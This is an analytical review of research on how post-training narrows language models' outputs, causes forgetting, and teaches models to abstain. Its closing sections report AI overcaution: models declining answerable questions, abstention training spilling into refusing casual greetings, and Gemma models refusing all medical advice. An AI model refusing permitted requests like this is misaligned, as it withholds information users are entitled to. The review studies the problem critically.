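A preference for familiar content can make familiar content disappear because the fables share a fixed total of probability, and the power magnifies the ratios between them. The Tortoise goes from five times as likely as the Lion to 125 times as likely. Nearly everyone knows all five fables, and raters with this bias would prefer the Lion to an obscure story. But the Lion loses probability to the Tortoise, which is slightly more familiar. In this example, only a fable with a base probability above about 0.29 becomes more likely, so even The Boy Who Cried Wolf becomes rarer.

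The table treats each fable as a single response, although a real model can tell the same fable in many ways. The power applies to each complete wording, which can change which fable is most likely. Suppose the base model spreads the Tortoise's 0.40 evenly over 1,000 wordings and the Lion's 0.08 evenly over ten. Each Lion wording is then 20 times as probable as each Tortoise wording, and a power of 3 would make the Lion 80 times as likely as the Tortoise overall. Such a bias would favour content with a fixed, often-repeated wording, such as a stock joke, over common content that people tell in many ways.

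When RLHF starts from an SFT model instead of the base model, the bias multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. This adds to any narrowing that SFT has already caused.

### How strong the preference is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and tested how well the difference between the two responses in a pair predicted which one got the higher helpfulness rating.

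The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Raters preferred a response that was one standard deviation more typical than the alternative about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

The regression controlled only for correctness, so many other explanations are possible. A clear, well-organised answer is both easier to predict and more helpful than a muddled one, so some of the apparent bias may be good judgement. Length is another likely confounder. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a review of biases in reward models, collects evidence that people's preferences depend partly on response length and that RLHF greatly amplifies this. Longer responses may also have a higher average probability per token, because later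 tokens have more context. The estimated effect of familiarity could then include an effect of length.

The result may also reflect a preference for the style of particular models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models give higher scores to text to which a given language model assigns unusually high probability compared with other models. It implicates the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in public preference data. A reward model could therefore learn to favour those models' style rather than what is common in human writing.

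In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four preference data sets and counted how often five smaller base models also assigned the preferred response the higher probability.

| Data set | Who chose the preferred response | Preferred response was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 52–56% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56–61% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
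| Skywork Preference | A mixture of sources | 59–62% |

The effect is fairly consistent, although the lowest figure, 51.6%, is too close to 50% to rule out chance with 2,500 pairs. But this test doesn't control for quality. The version of *Verbalized Sampling* submitted to ICLR 2026 presents the same percentages partly as a sign that base models agree with human preferences before any preference training. That reading is reasonable, since a base model that gives better answers a higher probability would produce the same numbers even if raters had no bias.

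The comparison between data sets also weakens the psychological explanation. GPT-4's choices favoured probable text about as much as people's did, and more than the choices of the people who compared summaries. Mere exposure and activity in the smiling muscles can't explain GPT-4's preference. A bias in AI-written labels would still narrow a model trained on them, but its cause would be different.

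Judges in West and Potts's poetry experiment showed almost no preference for the less original poems. This is only weak evidence against a bias toward familiar text, because the experiment was small enough to have missed a modest effect.

### From the estimate to the power

Zhang and colleagues estimated α with a regression that used the average log-probability per token. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is L times that average for a response of L tokens. Their α should therefore be divided by L, making the power 1 + α/(βL).

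At α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, ignoring the units gives a power of 12.4. Accounting for them gives 3.3 for a five-token answer and 1.11 for a 100-token one. In the fable example, a power of 1.11 would raise the Tortoise from 0.40 to 0.42. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.01, the power for a 100-token answer would be 1.57 and the Tortoise would reach 0.52.

The uncorrected version can't be right either. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so an α of 0.57 on the total would mean that raters overwhelmingly preferred the shortest answers, when if anything they lean towards long ones. On these estimates, typicality bias could strongly narrow answers of a few words, such as a number or a name, but would have much less effect on which story a model tells.

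The formula also makes a prediction that is easier to check. Among equally good short answers, the base model's most probable answer should remain the most probable after tuning, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. Random numbers fit this, since West and Potts's base models already gave 7 most often and tuning made it more dominant. US states fit less well. Zhang and colleagues counted state names in RedPajama, a large collection of web text, and found that New York was the most common. A tuned model asked directly to name a state gave California 95% of the time and Texas almost all the rest. This isn't decisive, because many mentions of New York refer to the city, and the prediction is about how a base model would answer the question rather than how often each name occurs.

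### Narrowing without raters

A model's range of outputs can narrow without training on human preferences. Ordinary SFT has this effect, as did reinforcement learning in GX-Chen and colleagues' 1-or-2 task, so a reward for familiar text can't explain these results.

The narrowing can be too extreme for a mild bias to explain easily, even in models that may have had preference training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts on which a model should choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of calls gave the same option. On some prompts, the gap between the options' scores was over 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the base model's odds to the power of 3 would produce this result only if the base model already favoured that option by more than 100 to one. The paper attributes the failure to post-training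 aimed at following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train one model with the bias in its reward and another without it, so they have no direct measurement of how much narrowing it causes. Their data on Tülu 3 70B do give a rough limit. They had successive versions of the model write poems, and measured diversity by embedding distance. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 71% of the fall therefore came before any preference training, which leaves at most 29% for typicality bias in the preference data. (The ICLR submission gives 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after DPO, but the proportion lost is almost the same.)

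By the same calculation, using Karouzos and colleagues' stage-by-stage figures for Olmo 3, DPO accounts for about 35% of the total drop in the Instruct line and 6% in the Think line. So the most this bias could directly explain seems to range from almost nothing to about a third of the drop. The real share is probably smaller, because DPO can narrow output for other reasons, including the way its loss redistributes probability and the removal of bad answers.

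However, these percentages depend on the order of the stages. DPO came after SFT, when there was less diversity left to lose, but in Tülu it still removed nearly half of what remained. That is a large effect for someone using the finished model, regardless of its share of the total loss.

Raters' preferences can also influence a model before its preference training starts. For example, text-davinci-002 learned from highly rated samples, and a preference for familiar text could have affected which samples were rated highly. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on responses from another model that has been through RLHF may indirectly pick up the effects of the raters' bias. None of the stage-by-stage comparisons can separate this indirect influence from the other effects of SFT.

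## Forgetting during post-training

Post-training can make an answer less likely without erasing the knowledge behind it, but it can also damage the knowledge itself. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new data changes weights that older knowledge depends on, and performance on the older material falls sharply.

A closed question can usually distinguish narrowing from forgetting. Suppose a tuned model has stopped offering The Lion and the Mouse when users ask for a fable. If it has only become more likely to tell The Tortoise and the Hare instead, it should still answer correctly when asked which animal gnaws through the lion's ropes. If training has overwritten the story, it will probably get that question wrong too. Narrowing can therefore leave test scores unchanged, while forgetting should lower them. But a lower score doesn't prove forgetting, because the model may have stopped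 answering in the form the test requires.

### How new facts interfere with old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how the interference works in a very small model. Each fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for its subject, and a value, which is the answer. One layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state (the model's internal representation), and another turns the hidden state into probabilities for the possible answers. A training step on a new fact changes the first layer, which moves the hidden state of every old fact too:

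change in old hidden state ∝ −(new key · old key) × error on the new fact.

The dot product measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is zero, the old fact does not change. But keys usually share some structure, so learning about one person also changes what the model has stored about others.

This shift has two parts. First, if the new answers are similar in kind, their errors push every old hidden state in the same direction. The old facts then all become unreadable at once, but their relative positions hardly change. Second, each new fact moves the old ones in its own way. These movements are small at first, but they build up and gradually scramble the old facts.

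Palit and colleagues also trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts, then partly recovered before declining slowly. The fine-tuning data contained none of the old facts, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. When the new biographies overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly without collapsing first.

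The small model suggests why recall can recover. A normalisation layer rescales every hidden state to a fixed length, so a large shift common to all of them shrinks the part that identifies each fact. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, so training reverses the shift. A test taken when recall was lowest would have suggested that the old facts were gone. Palit and colleagues designed their data to produce this effect, so it isn't clear how much of the forgetting in ordinary post-training is reversible in this way.

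### Counting the answers a model loses

Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others gets the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and it also counts changes from wrong to right. The study covers almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

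On a multiple-choice test, some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. With k options, a model that guesses at random makes k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so the share of lucky answers is (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues multiply that share by the error rate after training:

forgetting due to chance = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

Take a test with four options on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%. The lucky share before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 2%, so chance explains 2 of the 10 points and leaves 8. (The paper's text says about 6, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

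The correction is probably too small. It treats a question that the model guessed before training as no harder than average afterwards, but the model usually still doesn't know the answer. Suppose training changes nothing, and a model with 80% accuracy guesses afresh whenever it doesn't know an answer. It guesses on 26.7% of the questions, and for 3 in 16 of those the first guess will be right and the second wrong, which is 5% of the test. The formula removes only 1.3 points, so it would report 3.7% forgetting when there was none.

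Real models probably repeat many of their guesses, which reduces this error. Harmon and colleagues suspect that INTELLECT-2 hardly differs from its starting model, yet its adjusted forgetting rate was 1.3%. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise, but the larger figures for instruction tuning are unlikely to be.

| Category | Qwen2.5 7B, lost | Qwen2.5 7B, gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained |
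|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5% | 5.2% | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 15.0% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Liberal arts | 6.6% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Science and technology | 5.4% | 11.9% | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Maths | 4.2% | 19.0% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| All questions | 8.2% | 11.0% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Harmon and colleagues describe overall forgetting as low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge. This is much lower than many earlier studies found. Larger models generally forgot a little less. Among the general Qwen2.5 models, total forgetting was 8.5% at 3 billion parameters and 6.7% at 32 billion. Training base models on reasoning mostly gave similar results, with bigger gains in maths and logic.

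The largest losses are fairly weak evidence that instruction tuning damages cultural knowledge in particular. Before tuning, Llama answered about 79% of the culture questions correctly, after adjusting for guesses, and it lost nearly a third of those answers. But the culture category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and the knowledge category includes counting objects and a reading test. Most of the questions about history, geography, law and religion are in liberal arts, where losses were much smaller and gains offset most or all of them. The base models' prompts also included a few worked examples and the tuned models' prompts didn't, which may have helped the base models most on unusual tasks.

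### Lost answers and changed habits

Harmon and colleagues warn that when a model loses an answer, it may still hold the information even though the prompt no longer elicits it. Some of the gains may likewise come from better elicitation of what the base model already knew.

In Harmon and colleagues' own tests, models with extra pretraining on code seemed to forget a great deal when the prompt used a chat format, mostly because they replied with code and put the answer somewhere inside it. They seemed to forget much less when the prompt included examples. Some models trained to reason about code answered multiple-choice questions with the number in an option instead of the option's letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21% of answers, which Harmon and colleagues attributed mainly to the model following the prompt poorly, including producing stretches of random multilingual text.

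Very narrow training can produce even bigger losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models fine-tuned for maths, coding or nutrition with the models they came from. Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33 percentage points. The nutrition models had learned to estimate the nutrients in meals from English descriptions. After this training, they recognised 23% of non-food prompts as such, down from 99%, and one responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. They answered 2% of non-English queries in the right language, down from 77%.

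Tang and colleagues treat this as forgetting of a general ability to understand language. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to answer every prompt with a nutrition estimate. The team recovered about 94% of the lost general performance by giving the fine-tuned model's response to the original model, which then wrote the final answer. This is useful in practice, but it can't show what the fine-tuned model has retained, because the original model's weights produce the answer.

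Knowledge scores can also hold steady while other abilities decline. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models further training on legal or medical data. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages. SFT caused the largest declines. DPO caused smaller ones and, when applied after SFT, restored some of what the models had lost. This suggests that SFT had not erased those abilities, although more than half of the DPO data was general material and may have retaught some of them.

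### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

SFT usually damages other abilities more than reinforcement learning does, at least when both start from the same model and train on the same task. In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen instruct models on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. For SFT, they used correct responses from a larger Llama model as examples. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. They then measured the gain on the training task and the average drop on the other tasks, which included maths and safety tests.

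| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

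All figures are percentage points, and a negative drop is a small improvement. SFT gained more than reinforcement learning on instructions for both models and slightly more on knowledge for Qwen, but it had a larger drop elsewhere in every row. In tests on smaller models, a lower learning rate reduced the drop from SFT, but the model also learned the task less well.

Three differences could explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. Reinforcement learning often has a KL penalty, GRPO weights each response by how it compares with the rest of its group, and the training responses come from the current model. Chen and colleagues tested each one. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without the group comparison, mostly learned less but still caused far less forgetting than SFT.

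The remaining possible explanation for the forgetting was the source of the responses. SFT on correct responses from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues had the current model generate new examples at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar accuracy on the task with little or no forgetting. This is the paper's most useful result because it suggests that developers can avoid much of the forgetting without switching to reinforcement learning.

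This may be partly because an SFT step makes larger updates on tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probability, as described earlier, and another model's text contains more of these tokens than its own text does.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simulation in which bell curves represent old knowledge and a new task. When the model was a single curve, training with an SFT-like objective lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old knowledge, slightly less than the 0.70 lost with an RL-like objective. When the model had a second curve that could move to the new task, the SFT-like objective lost 0.12, while the RL-like one left the old curve almost intact. The second case is arguably more realistic, because a language model has many ways of responding. But when the new task was further away, the RL-like objective also began to erode the old knowledge. Reinforcement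 learning may therefore preserve old knowledge only when the model can already do something close to what the reward requires.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to its tendency to end up close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between that distance and forgetting, so distance seems to matter but isn't the whole explanation. For example, after training on the knowledge task, a small Llama model had moved less far with SFT on its own initial responses than with SFT on the larger model's, yet it forgot more.

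These experiments may also exaggerate how much SFT erases. After two passes of SFT on a set of arithmetic puzzles, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero. So little training seems more likely to have made the model treat every request as an arithmetic puzzle than to have removed its ability to converse.

Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting from SFT and reinforcement learning when they compared models trained for reasoning. They used released models from different developers, with different data and amounts of training, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. It suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning in a controlled test may not appear in released models.

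### Forgetting within a reinforcement learning run

A model can keep its scores on other tasks and still lose solutions to the task it is training on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied losses that training itself causes, with a fixed set of prompts, in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*.

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, the prompts that give a signal change, and so do the responses it learns from. Training on new problems may then overwrite what the model learned on those it had already mastered. If a solution becomes too rare to be sampled, the reward can't reinforce it. With groups of eight, for example, a problem that the model solves 30% of the time will produce at least one correct response in 94% of groups. At a success rate of 0.5%, only 4% of groups will contain one.

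Shen and colleagues record each problem's best pass@1 so far. The attained gain is the average rise from the starting value to that best, and the unrecovered loss is the average fall from the best to the current value. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths, the gain was 28.2 points and the loss 17.5, so overall accuracy rose by only 10.7 points. Some of this loss may be noise, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

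Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of the changing data by saving successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and using them for SFT. They trained one copy of the model on the responses in their original order and another on the same responses shuffled. They also tried the original order with replay, which mixes successful responses from earlier in the sequence into each training step. The table shows pass@64, the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

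| Task and model | Original order | Shuffled | Original order with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 79.6 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.9 | 59.4 | 59.1 |
| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 46.8 | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 73.2 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 77.6 | 79.3 | 79.2 |

Training in the original order gave a lower pass@64 than shuffling in five of the six cases, and more unrecovered loss in all six. Since the two copies trained on the same responses with the same settings, the order must have caused the difference. But some of the gaps are tiny, and the replay version had extra examples at every step.

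A live training run can replay earlier responses, but it can't shuffle them with later ones, which don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues added a small imitation term to GRPO that trains the model on its own earlier successes, favouring problems it rarely solves. Pass@64 rose in all eight settings, including from 42.7% to 57.8% for Llama on maths and from 70.3% to 83.7% for Qwen3-1.7B on coding. Pass@1 rose in seven settings and fell by 0.9 points in the other.

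The most striking case was a set of arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Ordinary GRPO largely stopped improving within 150 steps, when hardly any prompts still gave a training signal. Its final pass@1 was 31.8%, compared with 58.6% with replay.

A KL penalty towards the starting model is a less direct remedy, because it protects what that model could already do but not anything learned since. In the coding tests, where the starting model solved nearly every problem within 64 tries, the penalty preserved most of the coverage. On maths, it left more lost coverage unrecovered than replay did.

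*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a related pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base model's initial solutions became less probable during training, whether they were right or wrong. Performance improved on problems the base model already solved often and declined on those it rarely solved. Both studies' results are at least as consistent with crowding out as with erasure, since training can miss a solution that has become rare but has not been erased. Both studies measure how many problems the model solves, so they don't show whether replay would preserve several different solutions to one problem, or a wider range of stories.

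### Predicting ordinary text

Another way to look for lost pretraining content is to measure how well a tuned model predicts text that people wrote. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF-tuned versions. The tuned models were worse at predicting every type of text tested, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and news. This was true even of conversations with chat assistants, which are much closer to what the tuned models had learned to write.

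Li and colleagues then trained both the base and the tuned models further on the type of text in each test, and the tuned models still did worse. This suggests that the change isn't trivial to reverse, but they say they haven't settled whether the ability remains somewhere in the weights. The tuned models also started this training further behind, and might have caught up with more of it. Because the study compared only base models with finished ones, its results don't show how much of the effect came from RLHF and how much from the SFT before it.

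Perplexity can rise without any forgetting. In the earlier example of typicality bias, probability shifted from the other fables to the Tortoise. If people keep choosing fables in the original proportions, the model's perplexity on their choices rises from 4.3 to 6.7, even though the model retains all five fables.

Li and colleagues found other signs of narrowing. When the tuned models continued their own text, their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models. In 100 responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60 on average, though the text between the repeated passages varied considerably. Li and colleagues suggest that the repeated passages act as an outline that helps the model stay coherent over a long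 response. If so, writing well at length may require some loss of predictive ability.

Newer comparisons found that tuning makes prediction worse. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured prediction by how far a model could compress a text and found that post-training impaired prediction. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that perplexity was more than 4 points higher for Llama-7B-Chat than for its base model, and nearly 3 points higher for a DPO version of OLMo-7B.

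*BehaviorBox* also compared which words each model predicted better. The Llama base model was better at details of sources and archival formatting, and the OLMo base model was better at some particular names and words, such as "genus" in descriptions of fish. The tuned models were better at conversational phrases and common constructions such as "have a word with". This is roughly what we would expect if tuning moved probability from specific material to stock phrases, but it doesn't show whether the specific material is gone.

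*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) ran a broader test, comparing models with people's behaviour instead of their writing. Base models matched human behaviour better than post-trained ones, and newer Qwen base models continued to improve. The gap varied between models and types of experiment. The paper suggests that training for correct reasoning may overwrite the shortcuts and biases that base models learn from human text. This would make models less useful for simulating human decisions, even if their own answers became more accurate.

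## Familiar content that the model declines to give

Some answers are missing because post-training has taught the model to reply that it doesn't know, even to questions it would have answered correctly. Developers accept this loss to reduce made-up answers. On one hard factual test, the top-scoring current model seems to decline at most about a tenth of the questions it could answer correctly, and probably fewer. Models that decline more often may withhold many more correct answers, but direct measurements are scarce.

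### How a model learns to say "I don't know"

A base model asked about an obscure person usually continues with something plausible, because pretraining rewards it for predicting text, not admitting ignorance. To change this, a developer first tests the model on a set of questions. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) calls the questions the model gets right "known" and the rest "unknown". In the simplest method, the developer keeps the correct answers to the known questions, replaces the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know", and runs SFT on both sets.

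To handle new questions, the model needs something in its internal state that differs between the two groups of labelled questions, because memorising those labels won't help. The obvious candidate is how familiar the subject is.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain why this works. When fine-tuning includes a fact that the base model never learned, the model has little to connect the question with the answer. It can still lower its loss by learning how unfamiliar questions tend to be answered. The best it can do is a blind guess, which is the single distribution of responses that minimizes total loss over all the unfamiliar examples, regardless of the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a tuned model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

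They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version approached an even spread, while those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C.

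For short factual questions, Kang and colleagues drew 12 answers to each from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models:

- The first saw the true answer to every question. It gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- The second saw "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and increasingly declined them.
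- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but regardless of familiarity. It declined familiar questions about as readily as unfamiliar ones.

Careless labelling can train a model to withhold answers it can produce. Even the careful version does this to some extent, because a question that the base model answered correctly five times out of 12 still counts as unfamiliar and is labelled "I don't know".

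In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should give it. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p) on average by answering, which is above zero only if p exceeds 0.6. The best policy is therefore to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. When declining also earned −3, answering with any chance of being right earned more on average than declining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions.

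A model can become more cautious without losing correct content, though. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on text from the same base model they were tuning. Most of the base model's statements about unfamiliar subjects were wrong, so the reward model learned to give such statements low scores. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised the share of stated facts that were true from 47% after SFT to 64% for biographies, and from 45% to 80% for plots. The responses contained at least as many true facts as before.

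These results all come from one small model. Kang and colleagues also leave open what happens with partly familiar questions, where a model seems most likely to decline questions it could answer correctly.

Later work found that this kind of training often makes models decline too much. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes this to two conflicts in the data. First, two questions can look almost the same to the model but have opposite labels, so training it to decline one leads it to decline the other. Second, the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning, so it may become able to answer a question still labeled "I don't know". Choosing training examples to account for both conflicts reduced the excess refusals. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the training may also fail to carry over to other subject areas.

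### Internal signals for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside Google's Gemma 2 models that track whether an entity is familiar. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate signals, to look for signals active on only one of the two groups. One signal responded to known entities of all four types, and another to unknown ones. Asking when LeBron James was born activates the first, and asking the same about an invented player, Wilson Brown, activates the second.

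These signals are present in the base model, before any training to admit ignorance, yet they affect whether the chat model declines. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity signal, the smallest chat model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they prevented the model from producing that signal, it declined far fewer. Post-training apparently taught the model to use an existing signal to decide when to decline. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

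Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a circuit that makes the model say it has too little information is on by default. If the question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switches that circuit off and the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger the signal, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

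Claude's default of declining may not apply to all models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, comparing the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an admission of ignorance. Through about the first 80% of the layers, the balance moved towards answering, even when the model ended up declining. The signals for declining mostly arrived later and were often too weak to reverse this shift. The two studies used different methods, so their results don't strictly conflict.

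### When the signal misfires

In the misfire that Anthropic describes, a person's name activates Claude's known-entity signal even though the model has no other information about the person. The signal switches off the default refusal to answer, and the model makes something up.

The opposite error is to withhold something the model knows. Ferrando and colleagues made a chat model decline a question about a famous basketball player by strengthening its unknown-entity signal. The signal also weakened the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name, so the model may have failed to recall the fact rather than withheld it. The intervention was also about twice as large as the model's whole internal state at that layer, so natural errors may work differently. In Claude, strengthening the signals for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about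 Jordan.

Models also decline answerable questions without any intervention. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, they leaned towards declining 32% of answerable questions on average. A model may not know the answer to an answerable question, and two of the three test sets relied on supplied passages instead of memory, so this figure doesn't measure withheld knowledge. Strengthening the signals for answering cut it to 21%, but the models then answered 42% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30%. A small classifier that read the relevant signals cut it to 13% and made more correct decisions overall, so the signals evidently contained better information about when to answer than the models used.

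Safety training can add to the problem. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared admissions of ignorance with refusals of harmful requests in three model families. The two produced similar shifts in the models' internal state. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on admissions of ignorance, but one trained on admissions of ignorance was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. Models answered substantially fewer factual questions correctly when they were trained to admit ignorance after safety training, while the opposite order largely preserved their accuracy.

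*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a broader spillover. Steering models towards declining, using a signal derived only from question-answering tests, raised the share of conversational openers they declined from 8–14% to 64–90%. A Llama model answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no previous conversation.

A model can also decline a whole topic, which can look like good awareness of its limits. *HalluLens* (2025) tested models with questions about things that don't exist. Llama-3.1-405B treated them as real 11% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 67% of the time. Google's Gemma models scored perfectly on invented medicines because they declined to give any medical advice, so they presumably also withheld information they had learned about real medicines.

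### How much current models withhold

Until recently, the bigger problem was that models declined too rarely. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tested factual knowledge on more than 40 topics, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Size doesn't seem to help much. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were hardly better at declining when they should. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about Minecraft features that were too new for them to know. They found no clear link between how often a model admitted ignorance and its size or release date. When the models had no documents to consult, turning on reasoning made eight of 13 admit ignorance less often. In many of the cases where a model stopped admitting ignorance, it claimed instead that the feature didn't exist.

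Declining to answer lowers the share of questions a model gets right, since a guess is sometimes correct. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly. GPT-5 answered fewer correctly overall, but it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted. It therefore attempted at most 57.0/64.3, or 89%, of the questions and declined at least 11%. We can't tell from these figures how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

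In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of questions answered correctly at its maximum setting. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. If it knew the answers to all of that 9%, its accuracy could rise to about 88% at most.

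*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) re-asked true-or-false questions that models had declined to answer, this time without the option "Unknown". The accuracy of the new answers gives an estimate of the share k that a model knows. If the model guesses the rest, its accuracy should be k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. Pooled over six combinations of model and data set, k was about 32%, with a range from 5% to 67%.

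For a model that gets a share A right and declines a share D, the withheld part of its knowledge is kD / (A + kD). With A = 79% and D = 9%, this gives:

| Share of declined answers that the model knows | Lost accuracy, percentage points | Share of known answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 32% | 2.9 | 3.5% |
| 67% | 6.0 | 7.1% |
| 100% | 9.0 | 10.2% |

Only the last row is an upper limit based on Fable's own results. The other rows take k from older models and a different kind of question, and 32% may well be too high. Choosing between true and false is easier than producing a fact, and a model that was 66% sure of every item would give the same k without firmly knowing any of them. *No Answer Needed* (2025) also found that "I don't know" responses occurred when an internal measure of confidence was very low, which suggests that most of the declined answers would have been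 wrong.

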